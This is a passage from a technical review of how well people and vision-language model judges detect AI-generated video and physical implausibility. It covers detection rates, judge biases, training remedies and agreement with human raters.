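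Pairs are easier because the observer gets evidence from two clips and doesn't need a criterion for how suspicious a single clip has to look. An unbiased observer correctly judges a proportion Φ(d-prime/2) of single clips, where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion, but accuracy on pairs equals the AUC. Using pairs would raise accuracy from 57% to about 60% on the Gen-4.5 test and from 65% to 71% on the public-speaking clips.

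The format therefore accounts for a few percentage points. An observer who was right about 80% of pairs would be right about 72% of single clips, far better than participants did in the Gen-4.5 test. Seeing the same scene in both clips might help people more than the formula implies, because any difference between them would stand out.

Sound also made a modest difference. The news-feed survey used 30 of its videos both with and without sound, and accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. The researchers suspect that feed-like conditions explain the rest of the low scores, but they didn't test the same clips under more favourable conditions.

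The choice of clips seems to affect detection rates most. In the public-speaking test, the hit rate ranged from 25% to 77% depending on the generator, even though the format stayed the same. The same participants recognized 74.5% of the fakes from one of the older collections. A score from any of these tests depends on the particular clips at least as much as on people's ability to spot fakes.

Combining several reviewers' ratings of a video can improve accuracy. When Postiglione and colleagues combined the roughly six ratings each home video received, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 92.8%. Six people who were each right 78.4% of the time, with completely independent errors, would reach about 93% by majority vote. The researchers gave more weight to people who had done well on other clips, which requires some clips with known answers. Combining ratings may work less well for physical errors,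 because reviewers are likely to miss the same ones.

### What gives a clip away

Few of these studies recorded why people called a clip fake. In their first eye-tracking study, Shi and colleagues asked the 40 participants afterwards how they had decided. Twenty-five described looking for things that didn't fit the physical world, and one of them mentioned events that defied the laws of physics. The other fifteen went by a general impression, such as artificial textures or a scene that looked too perfect.

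Participants therefore often reported using physics as a cue. But half of the clips in that study showed physics demonstrations, which would encourage them to think about physics. Participants also described the session as a whole, so their accounts don't establish how they judged any one clip.

Klein and colleagues also used eye tracking and found that faulty movements of living things attracted more attention than faults in texture. However, a movement can look wrong for a living thing without being physically impossible.

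Some generated ASMR clips contained gross physical violations. In one, a tomato keeps its shape after a knife has sliced it. In another, the knife cuts into the hand holding the fruit. Wang and colleagues say such errors were immediately apparent to people, which may partly explain why people scored so well.

But the annotators also heard the sound whenever a clip had any, and Sora 2 often produced human speech where a listener would expect the noise of the action. Someone could have recognized those clips as fake by sound alone. Models had an even easier cue in the visible Sora watermark. Removing it reduced GPT-5's accuracy on the Sora 2 clips from 95.4% to 53.4%.

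In the home videos, only the face is artificial. The cup, the closet door and the person's arms come from a camera recording, so the videos contain almost no physical violations that could help people identify the fakes. People can score 78.4% on such a test without noticing any.

### Recognizing a fake without finding the flaw

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs*, measured how much these two abilities can differ. For their dataset, DeeptraceReward, annotators examined 3,318 generated clips frame by frame and marked 4,334 flaws. They drew a box around each flaw, noted when it started and ended, and explained many of the flaws in words. In 6% of the clips, they could not tell whether the video was generated.

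Nine categories cover about 90% of the flaws that the annotators classified. Several are physical violations, such as a ball swerving in mid-air, a beer glass sliding by itself, or a person vanishing mid-step, while sudden blurring is a fault in the picture. None specifically covers objects falling or rolling at the wrong rate, the kind of error people are worst at seeing. The researchers had also discarded clips whose physical interactions were implausible throughout, so the dataset contains fewer physical violations than the generators produced.

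They then trained a fairly small model to separate real clips from generated ones and to locate and explain the flaws. It classified 99.4% of clips correctly. Its overall score was only 70.2%, and even that average includes the classification result:

(99.4 + 70.6 + 32.6 + 78.1) / 4 = 70.2

The model scored 70.6 for its explanations, which GPT-4.1 graded against the annotators' explanations. It scored 32.6 for how well its boxes matched theirs, measured as the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half would score about 33. The model scored 78.1 for timing because its estimates of when the flaw starts were off by an average of 21.9% of the clip's length. Without the classification result, the average score is about 60.

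Fu and colleagues also trained a version without the explanations and starting times, and it classified 99.6% of clips correctly. The model could evidently recognize generated clips without being taught what was wrong with them. It may not have needed the flaws at all, because the real clips came from a separate collection with a lower average resolution, which could have helped the model distinguish them.

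Near-perfect classification of clips as real or generated is almost useless to an engineer who wants to know whether to trust the path of a ball in a simulation, because the engineer already knows that a model generated the clip.

### What a fake-detection score can show about physics

People could do very well on a deepfake test without noticing any physical violations, as the face swaps show. Someone who would notice every visible violation could still do badly, because a generated clip may not contain any. For example, five seconds of a person talking at a desk, or a shot of a building, includes few movements that could break a law of motion.

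If anyone who notices an impossible event calls the clip generated, the hit rate is an upper limit on the share of generated clips in which people noticed such an event. For the public-speaking clips, that limit is 52.6%. The true share is probably much lower, since people also called a quarter of the real clips generated.

The assumption is reasonable for an obvious violation but weaker for a subtle one. A viewer may notice that a ball fell oddly, decide that it was hollow or that someone had slowed the footage down, and still accept the clip as real.

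A better test would include both generated clips without physical errors and real recordings played backwards. If viewers had to say whether the events were possible, those who judged by texture would accept the reversed recordings and reject the generated clips, while those who judged by physics would do the opposite. Reversed footage would test only some kinds of violation, because many simple motions, such as a ball thrown straight up and caught again, look equally plausible in both directions.

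### Doubt about real footage

People also make the opposite error, mistaking real video for generated video. Participants in the Gen-4.5 test did this with 42% of the real clips. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, people did it with about 52% of the real nature clips, perhaps because striking scenery can look artificial.

That suspicion can be mistaken for an ability to detect generated video. The same participants flagged as AI-generated 61% of the nature clips in which a model had extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame, but they flagged untouched nature footage almost as often. The researchers conclude that viewers tend to assume clips are synthetic. That was true of nature scenes, but across the whole test participants answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time.

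Seeing generated videos may make people more suspicious. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a paper presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into two groups. The first group watched generated videos, clearly labelled, while the second watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. The first group reported more doubt about whether these later videos were authentic, and less confidence in their own judgments.

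*Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) found a related effect in two experiments with 2,000 people in total. When video communication used AI retouching, replaced backgrounds or avatars, people trusted each other less and were less confident in their judgments.

The doubt that Wolf and colleagues' participants reported doesn't show that they became worse at detection, since they may only have lowered their criterion. For example, if viewers of the public-speaking clips lowered theirs enough to raise their false-alarm rate from 24% to 36%, their hit rate would rise from 53% to about 66% at the same d-prime, and J would hardly change. Some extra suspicion might even help a reviewer who misses half of the faults.

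Suspicion of real footage would be more of a problem when a reviewer uses that footage as a reference. In the simulated-water experiment, recordings of the real event made people's rankings far more consistent, but those participants had no reason to doubt the recordings. After a day of watching generated splashes, a reviewer might mark a real recording as faulty because the splash looks strange.

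## How vision-language models judge physics, and how they fail

Human review of generated video is slow, so developers often use a *model judge*, a vision-language model prompted or trained to rate whether a clip is physically plausible. The judges in *Physion-Eval* passed most of the clips in which people had already found clear errors. This is partly because each stage of turning a clip into an answer can discard evidence that the model needs to judge it correctly.

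### From clip to verdict

Most judges receive only a sample of a video's frames, usually taken at regular intervals. Google's interface for its Gemini models took one frame per second when Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) used it for *IntPhys 2*, a test of intuitive physics.

Suppose a ball takes half a second to fall 1.23 m, and the judge receives two frames per second. Only one frame then shows the ball in the air, which gives its position but not its speed. Two frames would give an average speed, and the judge would need three to tell whether the ball was speeding up. It would need at least six frames per second to be sure of getting three.

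If gravity is 40% too weak, the same fall lasts 0.65 seconds. Depending on when sampling starts, two frames will show the ball in the air about 29% of the time, which could not happen in a correct fall. Otherwise only one frame will, and the sample could equally have come from a correct clip. Short-lived errors are also easy to miss. If an object vanishes for an eighth of a second, a judge that sees two frames per second will catch it only a quarter of the time.

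Giving models more frames doesn't necessarily help. Bordes and colleagues gave their models up to 120 frames per clip, and most did worse as the number rose. Gemini 3.0 Pro also did worse with more frames in *Physion-Eval*.

Next, an image encoder divides each frame into a grid, typically 16 by 16 or 27 by 27 patches, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a *token* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *TRAVL*). If a frame shows a scene 2.7 m high, each row of the 27 by 27 grid covers 10 cm, the same size as the error at landing in the earlier example of a slightly slow two-metre fall. Patch size is not a hard limit on precision, because a token can carry some information about where an edge lies inside its patch. But the encoders were trained mainly to match pictures with descriptions, which rarely requires an exact position.

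Most encoders also process each frame separately, so nothing in the tokens links the ball in one frame to the ball in the next. Some models then compress the tokens further. Video-ChatGPT reduces 25,600 tokens (256 patches in each of 100 frames) to one average per frame and one per patch position. The averages for the patch positions would be the same if the clip ran backwards.

The system then joins the tokens with the words of the question and passes everything to a language model. Bordes and colleagues found that the question's wording affected how well models did. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when asked for "yes" or "no" than for 1 or 0, and the best wording for one model was not always the best for another.

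Finally, the language model computes a probability for each word that could come next. A system that prints only the most likely word gives the same answer whether the probability of "yes" was 51% or 99%. Suppose a judge gives "plausible" a probability of 95% for every physically possible clip and 80% for every impossible one. It would print "plausible" every time and score a Youden's J of 0, although a cut-off at 90% would separate the clips perfectly. Anyone who can read the probabilities can choose the cut-off, which serves the same function as a human reviewer's criterion.

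Letting the model write before it decides may also help. Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026), who built the question-based checker *Physics Question Scene Graph*, got better answers by asking for a free response and then having the same model sort it into "yes" or "no".

### A readiness to say "plausible"

The best-documented failure of model judges is that they accept too many physically impossible clips as plausible. For *PhyDetEx*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (December 2025) collected 250 generated clips that contained a physical violation, although the prompts had asked for ordinary events. They added 250 plausible clips, some real and some generated, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by recognizing generated video. MiniCPM-V 4.5, an open model, was right about 97.6% of the plausible clips but only 10.4% of the implausible ones, which gives it a J of 0.08.

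Wang and colleagues prefer the F1 score because it combines results from both kinds of clip, but it largely hides the bias toward calling clips plausible. MiniCPM-V 4.5 has an F1 of 68.0, only 1.3 points above the 66.7 that their formula would give a judge that called every clip plausible.

The same researchers tested how much the bias depends on what the judge assumes about a clip's origin. They used an older collection, *Impossible Videos*, in which all the implausible clips were generated and all the plausible ones were real. The table shows the results for InternVL2.5 26B.

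| What the prompt said about the clip | Implausible clips flagged | Real clips flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 22% | 0.43 |
| It may be generated | 82% | 40% | 0.42 |
| It is generated | 90% | 48% | 0.42 |

The researchers conclude that the model has a latent understanding of physics, which it applies once it stops assuming that the footage is real. The unchanged J suggests a more modest reading, that the warning made the model more likely to label any video "implausible", much as labelled generated videos made human viewers more suspicious of real ones. The model's explanations of the violations did improve, though, so the warning may have done more than shift its criterion. The warning had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the largest model in this comparison.

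Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to training data, which consist almost entirely of real footage where nothing impossible happens. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *From Priors to Perception* that a model's expectations about an event can override what the video shows. In one of their examples, dominoes fall although the ball never touches them, and GPT-4o describes a transfer of energy that did not happen. In another, the ball rolls past and the dominoes stay up, which is possible, but the model reports that they fell.

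To find where such judgments go wrong, Zhao and colleagues compared what InternVL2.5-8B reported seeing in impossible clips with its verdict on each. Based on their percentages, the model described the decisive evidence correctly in only 9 of 127 clips. It still called the event possible in six of those nine, but nine clips are too few to be strong evidence of faulty reasoning. In the other 118, it failed to report what happened, so this model's errors seem to come mostly from perception.

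Model judges err in different ways. In *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, October 2026), models rated clips from 1 to 5 for plausibility. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B gave most clips the top score, whether real or generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 defaulted to the lowest score, so they did very badly on real footage. In *Physis-Lang* (2026), an automatic scorer from the VideoPhy-2 project gave similar middling scores to clips of very different quality, while GPT-5.5 told them apart better. An overseer therefore has to find out how a particular judge is biased before correcting it.

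### Answering without watching

A judge can also score well above chance without using the video. Motamed and colleagues gave GPT-4o the multiple-choice questions from the physics part of *Impossible Videos* without the clips. It answered 51.2% correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Each question offered four implausible events and one plausible one, and the wording nudged models towards an implausible answer.

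Motamed and colleagues built *ImplausiBench* (October 2025) to remove such cues. It has 150 real clips, each paired with a generated clip that starts from the same frame and contains a clear violation. Both clips in a pair share one question with seven options: three plausible, three implausible and "none of the above". Whenever a language model did well on a question without the video, the researchers rewrote the options. GPT-4o's score without the video fell to about 22%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing, so a few cues probably remain.

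The researchers then showed the clips to the models, asked whether the events followed physics and why, and had people check the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about every real clip but only 41.3% of the implausible ones. GPT-4o was right about 84.7% of the real clips and 32.7% of the implausible ones, and Qwen2.5-VL about 96.7% and 18.7%. To be right about an implausible clip, a model also had to say what was wrong with it, so the scores on implausible clips understate how often the models noticed that something was off.

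*ImplausiBench* removes cues in the wording, but, as in the viewer test in *Physion-Eval*, every implausible clip is generated and every plausible one is real. Video games avoid this weakness because they can supply both faulty and sound footage. For *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (July 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues collected 500 game clips with physics bugs and 500 without. The best method, a set of prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified 69.2% of them correctly. Another method did better on the 39 clips with several violations (76.3%) than overall (67.0%), presumably because detecting any one violation was enough to classify the clip correctly.

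### Matched scenes and near-chance scores

*IntPhys 2* (June 2025) controls what its videos show more tightly than any of these tests. Bordes and colleagues used a game engine to make scenes in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either keeps going or changes course. Each outcome is possible in one version of the scene and impossible in the other, so a judge that looks only at the ball's motion, or only at the obstacle, will be right half the time.

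The scenes test whether objects continue to exist, keep their shape, move without jumps and block one another. The violations are far above any perceptual threshold, but something often hides the critical moment, so the judge has to remember what was there. The majority vote of three annotators was correct on 96.4% of the 1,012 clips in the main set. If their errors were independent, a single annotator would be right about 89% of the time.

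The models scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.6%, GPT-4o 53.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL 52.3% each. Even these figures overstate the models' typical accuracy, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result.

The only later scores are for fairly small open models. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) tested four newer models at one frame per second. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-8B both scored 49.9%, Cosmos-Reason2 scored 50.1% and LLaVA-OneVision-2 scored 48.0%. Although the first two tied, InternVL3.5-8B flagged only about 1% of the impossible clips and 1% of the possible ones, while Qwen3-VL flagged 24% of each. Both have a J of zero, so making InternVL3.5-8B flag clips as often as Qwen3-VL would not by itself improve its judgments.

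Nobody appears to have published *IntPhys 2* scores for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The 2025 results cover only earlier models, so they don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 would score.

### What newer models can do

Tests on other material show clear progress. *PhysVista* evaluates GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. In one task, the models must identify when a violation occurs. Peng and colleagues score each answer by dividing the time that the model's interval shares with the human annotators' interval by the total time the two intervals cover. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 55%, up from 47% for Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Sol averaged 53%, up from 42% for GPT-5.2. Two intervals of equal length must overlap by about 70% to score 55%, so the newer models usually identify roughly the right part of the clip.

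GPT-6 Sol also rated plausibility more accurately than GPT-5.2. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reference scores, compared with 0.33 for GPT-5.2. When the models compared the plausibility of two clips, GPT-6 Sol was right on about 54% of 100 pairs and Claude Opus 5.5 on about 57%. Some pairs showed two real clips, and the models tended to pick a winner when they should have called them equal.

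Identifying which physical law a video breaks is still hard for models. In a task where several principles could be violated at once, GPT-6 Sol picked exactly the right set 20.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

Another task tests models on physical properties that can't be determined from the video. A typical question is whether the friction between a hoop and someone's clothing is below a certain value, and the right answer is that the video doesn't provide enough information to tell. GPT-5.2 answered 76% of 180 such questions correctly, compared with 60% for GPT-6 Sol and 57% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that guesses at a hidden property when judging a video may call a physically correct outcome impossible or accept an incorrect one.

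*PhysVista* does not report what share of faulty clips each model would flag, or what share of sound ones, and both figures matter for oversight. Its generated clips come from a collection published in March 2025, and their errors are probably easier to see than those in clips from current generators.

Pothiraj and colleagues used somewhat newer clips, from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1. Their system breaks the check into small yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pillow visibly dents when a ball lands on it. It skips any question whose precondition has failed, such as one about a ball's fall when the ball was never dropped. GPT-5.5 wrote good questions but answered only about 65% of them correctly in June 2026. Splitting the check makes a mistake easier to trace, but each answer still depends on what the model can detect in the video.

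### Remedies and what they gain

Researchers have tried to improve judges by linking the frames, by training them on impossible events, and by supplying written evidence with the clip. The table shows how each method affects the two rates that make up J.

| Judge, remedy and test | Faulty clips flagged | Sound clips flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT with TRAVL, *ImplausiBench* | 10% → 84% | 1% → 43% | 0.09 → 0.41 |
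| Qwen2.5-VL 7B with PhyDetEx training, its own test set | 57% → 76% | 14% → 11% | 0.44 → 0.65 |
| InternVL2.5-8B with PhyAR, PriorPair | 13% → 51% | 1% → 8% | 0.12 → 0.43 |
| InternVL2.5-8B with PhyAR, *IntPhys 2* | 7% → 57% | 7% → 55% | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL with PhysMRV, *IntPhys 2* | 24% → 27% | 24% → 19% | 0.00 → 0.08 |

TRAVL addresses the missing link between frames. A separate program, CoTracker, follows small areas of the picture as they move. Inside the model, a step called *attention* updates each token with a weighted average of information from the others:

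new value of token *i* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ × (information from token *j*)

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is larger when token *j* is more relevant to token *i*. Across frames, TRAVL sets the weight to zero unless both tokens lie on the same track, so a token showing the ball receives information from the ball's earlier and later positions but not from the wall behind it. A second attention step compares patches within each frame. Motamed and colleagues trained only these added steps and the part that connects them to the language model, using 3,482 videos.

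TRAVL compares training that uses motion tracks with ordinary training on the same videos. After ordinary training, LLaVA-NeXT flagged 83% of implausible clips, up from 10%, but it also flagged 55% of the real ones. Its sensitivity (d-prime) was about 0.9 before training, an imprecise figure because it rests on two false alarms, and about 0.8 afterwards, so training had mostly lowered its threshold for flagging a clip. With the tracks, d-prime rose to about 1.2, so tracked motion seems to add some sensitivity. But the tracks only determine which patches the model compares, and TRAVL does not give it a measured speed or the depth of the scene.

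PhyDetEx relies on training data instead. Wang, Wang and Zhang took captions of real videos, had a language model rewrite each one to describe something impossible, and generated a clip from the new caption. This produced 2,588 pairs of clips that ideally differed only in the physical event. They used the pairs to train a small set of weights added to Qwen2.5-VL 7B, teaching it to answer "yes" or "no" first and then explain. This is the most convincing gain in the table because the model caught more faulty clips and raised fewer false alarms, on a test where some of the physically plausible clips were also generated.

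PhyAR, a method from Zhao and colleagues, trains a model to write down what it observes, then a physical interpretation, then a verdict. Each training step uses both clips of a matched pair. Their test, PriorPair, has 168 pairs. In about a quarter of them, both clips are physically possible and the model must judge whether an expected event happened, so the rates in the table cover more than physical violations. InternVL2.5-8B judged both clips correctly in 13.1% of pairs before training and 45.8% afterwards. Guessing would give 25%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.7%.

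The gain largely disappeared on *IntPhys 2*. The trained model flagged far more of the impossible clips, but also almost as many of the possible ones, so its accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.1%. A second model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, rose from 49.0% to 52.3%, which guessing could still produce on 1,012 clips. As Zhao and colleagues say, the reduction in bias carried over to this test, but the models barely improved at telling possible clips from impossible ones.

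PhysMRV needs no training. Before the judge answers, a model writes a caption of the clip and a structured list of its events. The system then looks up three similar cases and gives the judge the physical rules that applied to them, such as that objects do not vanish without a cause. This raised the accuracy of three of the four models on *IntPhys 2* by about four percentage points. For Qwen3-VL, both rates improved. The gain may be small because the list of events comes from another model that also receives only one frame per second, so the list cannot include events that fall between frames.

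### Do the gains hold on new generators?

A judge that has learned the typical mistakes of one generator may miss those of a newer one. Most of the remedies have not been properly tested on generators absent from their training data. TRAVL's training clips and *ImplausiBench* both include output from Runway, Pika and Kling. Wang, Wang and Zhang used their trained judge to rank newer generators, but did not report checking its verdicts on those generators' clips.

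The judge passed 86% of 50 clips from Sora 2, whereas annotators in *Physion-Eval* found errors in 79% of Sora 2's third-person clips. The two sets of clips came from different prompts, and the *Physion-Eval* clips may have been harder to generate correctly. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the judge missed many errors.

The best evidence comes from *PhyRubric* (November 2026), in which Chen, Kang and colleagues also address the problem of sampling. For each caption, they write a checklist of what should happen and what would count as a violation before anyone sees a video. An annotation program built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 scans the whole clip, then zooms in at the full frame rate wherever a checklist item requires it. They used this program to label 3,788 clips from four generators, and trained a smaller judge on the labels, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B.

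The small judge receives only the caption and evenly spaced frames, so it can still miss brief events. Chen and colleagues report that its judgments match people's about as well as Gemini 4 Argon's do, and that it generalizes well to generators not used in its training. The test included six such generators, including Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1.

That agreement may be somewhat inflated. The human annotators checked verdicts that the Claude-based program had already proposed, and the same program had supplied the judge's training labels. If the annotators left some of the program's mistakes uncorrected, the judge would be scored as correct for repeating them.

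The checklists also leave out the errors that people find hardest to see. They check whether a change goes in the right direction and happens in the right order, but by design they don't check how fast or how far it goes, so a ball that falls at 60% of Earth's gravity would pass.

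## How far model judges agree with human raters

Developers usually defend a model judge by showing that its scores agree with people's ratings of the same clips. But the same judge can do well on one measure of agreement and badly on another. The raters may also disagree with each other, or all miss the same error.

### What the usual measures leave out

The simplest measure is the share of clips on which two raters give the same answer. Some of that agreement is luck. Two raters who call 80% of clips plausible at random, without watching any, will still agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). *Kappa*, the usual chance-corrected measure, removes the lucky part:

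kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If both raters call 80% of clips plausible, chance agreement is 68%, so agreeing on 78% of clips gives a kappa of about 0.31. If both call half of the clips plausible, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 78% gives a kappa of 0.56. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between tests with different shares of faulty clips.

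A judge can also score high accuracy by rejecting nearly every clip if most clips are bad. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could tell which clips people had rated highly both for physics and for matching their description. Most clips were bad, so an older judge classified 75.6% of them correctly while rejecting nearly everything. Its other scores imply that it correctly recognized only about 0.3% of all clips as good. The paper's own judge was only slightly more accurate, at 79.1%, but it correctly recognized about 11% of all clips as good.

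Correlation shows whether clips that people rate higher also get higher scores from the judge. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. Neither changes if the judge scores every clip too high by the same amount, so a judge can correlate perfectly with people and still pass clips that they would reject. Both also tend to rise when a test mixes very good clips with very bad ones.

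Pairwise accuracy is the share of video pairs that a judge ranks in the same order as people do, and it depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. The automatic scorer in *PHYPROBE* ordered 66.1% of VideoPhy-2 pairs correctly when people's ratings differed by at least one point out of five, and 77.2% when they differed by at least three. The judge from Bansal and colleagues ordered 28.5% correctly at the one-point threshold, below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet its scores correlated more strongly with the VideoPhy-2 ratings than those of the other five judges compared. Its scores cluster at a few values, so it presumably scored many pairs as ties, which the test apparently counts as mistakes.

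AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a judge with an excellent AUC may still pass every faulty clip at its usual threshold. To calculate AUC, researchers have to divide the human ratings into two groups. Some leave out clips with middling ratings, which makes the judge's task easier.

### How far raters agree with each other

For VideoPhy-2, three people rated the physics of each clip from 1 to 5 without seeing the text description used to generate it. The raters came from a group of 12 crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. Bansal and colleagues report 75 to 80% raw agreement across their rating tasks, which includes some agreement by chance.

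*PHYPROBE* reports a small study in which four people without special expertise looked at 30 pairs of clips. For each pair, they chose which of two versions of the scoring program better captured the difference in how badly the clips broke physics. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.148. The published figures imply that two annotators agreed on about 67% of pairs on average, but chance alone would have produced 61% because most answers favoured the same version. The question was unusually indirect, and people would probably agree more on a direct one, such as whether a ball passed through a table.

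Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between annotators. In *Towards World Simulator*, Meng, Liao and colleagues (2024) had three annotators score 512 clips from 0 to 3, then averaged the scores and rounded up. Under that rule, scores of 3, 3 and 1 become a 3, so a serious fault that only one annotator notices may not lower the final score.

### From 0.11 to 0.81

Published correlations between model judges and human raters range from near zero to very high. On VideoPhy-2, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a Pearson correlation of 0.11 with people's physics ratings. Bansal and colleagues trained a smaller judge on about 50,000 human annotations and reached 0.37, including on clips from generators that were not in its training data. At that level, the judge's scores account for about 14% of the variation in the ratings.

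The highest figure comes from Meng, Liao and colleagues, whose checking system had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with people, compared with 0.19 for the next best method. They built their test, PhyGenBench, from 160 descriptions that each involve one physical law and an obvious outcome, such as an egg breaking when someone throws it at a rock. GPT-4o received the law along with the description and wrote questions about the key event and the order in which things should happen. The system therefore knew what to look for, and it is unlikely to do as well on clips where anything could go wrong. It was also more generous than people. It gave all eight generators a higher average score than the annotators did, by 0.03 to 0.09, where the averages ran from 0.30 to 0.51. (People rated clips for only 64 of the 160 descriptions, so part of this gap may come from the choice of clips.)

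Judges trained on one group's ratings may also learn that group's habits. The next table uses Spearman correlations from *PHYPROBE* to compare five judges on VideoPhy-2 and on VideoFeedback2, a set of rated clips from another project.

| Judge | VideoPhy-2 ratings | VideoFeedback2 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPhy-2's own judge | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VideoScore2, from the VideoFeedback2 project | 0.20 | 0.46 |
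| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| PHYPROBE, trained on both | 0.29 | 0.60 |

Each project's judge agreed best with its own raters and much less with the other project's. The two Gemini models agreed with the VideoPhy-2 raters far better than Gemini 2.0 Flash had, even without special training on either project's data. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better still, since GPT-6 Sol rated plausibility much more accurately than GPT-5.2 in *PhysVista*.

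### Specific questions and a doubtful ceiling

*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also gave its judges specific questions but found much weaker agreement than PhyGenBench had. It used eight yes-or-no questions for each of 1,115 scenes, such as whether an apple visibly speeds up as it falls. Fifty people with scientific or technical backgrounds answered the questions for 100 of the scenes. GPT-5.4, given written notes on the physics each scene should show, had the highest correlation with people's scores for these scenes, at 0.293. With 100 scenes, the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction, so the results are weak evidence of which judge is best.

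Meng, Cai and colleagues conclude that specific questions are essential. When they replaced all eight questions with a general one about whether the video showed the right physics, the judges' accuracy fell from between 63 and 75% to between 47 and 49%. But half of the correct answers for every scene are "yes" and half are "no", so a judge that gives the same answer to the general question eight times will score exactly 50%, whether or not that answer is right. Agreement with people is a fairer test, and it hardly changed for one judge, Qwen3.5-9B. Its correlation with people was 0.201 with specific questions and 0.196 with the general one. GPT-5.4 gained slightly more from the specific questions.

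The researchers also treat the accuracy of the majority human answer as an upper limit for automatic judges when a clip is ambiguous. This is doubtful because the answer key describes what a correct video would show. If a generated apple hangs in the air, people who say that it did not speed up disagree with the key, and the generator rightly loses a point. A judge that ignored the video and answered from textbook physics would match the key every time, so it would exceed the human limit without detecting a single error. Counting how often the judge gives the same answer as the majority would be a better way to use people as the reference for what is visible in a clip.

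### Ten judges and 439 robot clips

Milkey and colleagues ran a more informative test of how the question affects a judge. They had ten open-weight VLMs rate the 439 robot clips in *PhysicsLENS* from 1 to 4, including the 119 clips whose text stated a hidden property. Nine of the models received eight evenly spaced frames from each clip, and the tenth received four. The researchers calculated each score from the probabilities the model gave to the four ratings.

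One version of the question asked how physically plausible the video was. The other listed specific errors, including objects that pass through each other, vanish, float, change shape impossibly or move without being touched. It also included an instruction to ignore whether the robot succeeded and how much movement there was. The table shows the AUC against human ratings for the 320 clips without a hidden property.

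| Model | General question | Specific errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Eight of the ten models improved, and the average rose from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.64. The new question also helped on VideoPhy-2, where Qwen3-VL-32B went from 0.645 to 0.720. That test left out clips that people had rated 3 out of 5, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

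The full system combined the answers of all ten models with measurements of motion, such as how many tracked points disappeared in the middle of the picture. Its AUC for plausibility was 0.72 across all the clips. Qwen3-VL-32B did slightly better on its own with the specific question, perhaps because the full system also averages in several weak models. (Picking the best of ten models after seeing the results flatters it a little.)

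An AUC of 0.72 is still low for an overseer. If the scores for plausible and implausible clips follow normal distributions with equal spread, catching 95% of the implausible clips would mean rejecting about 79% of the plausible ones.

Some of that agreement may not come from judging physics. Milkey and colleagues also scored each clip by its generator's average rating, ignoring the clip's content. On the 119 hidden-property clips, this had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.71 for the full system. It works because the generators' average plausibility ratings differ so much on those clips, from 1.53 out of 4 for Wan 2.2 to 3.10 for MAGI. A judge could therefore agree with people quite well just by recognizing each generator's visual style.

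Among clips from a single generator, that shortcut does no better than chance, with an AUC of exactly 0.5. The full system still reached 0.67 on the hidden-property clips. That figure is more relevant to an engineer who has to separate good clips from bad ones made by the same video world model.

The judges were worse at identifying what was wrong. When the researchers compared clips with different violations, the models' average AUC for recognizing a particular type was 0.53 to 0.58 in most cases and 0.82 for fluids. Two thirds of the faulty clips contained several types of violation, which makes it harder to recognize any one of them.

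### How noisy ratings limit agreement

Each clip in *PhysicsLENS* has only one rating, from a member of the research team, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model judges' errors and how much from noise in the human ratings.

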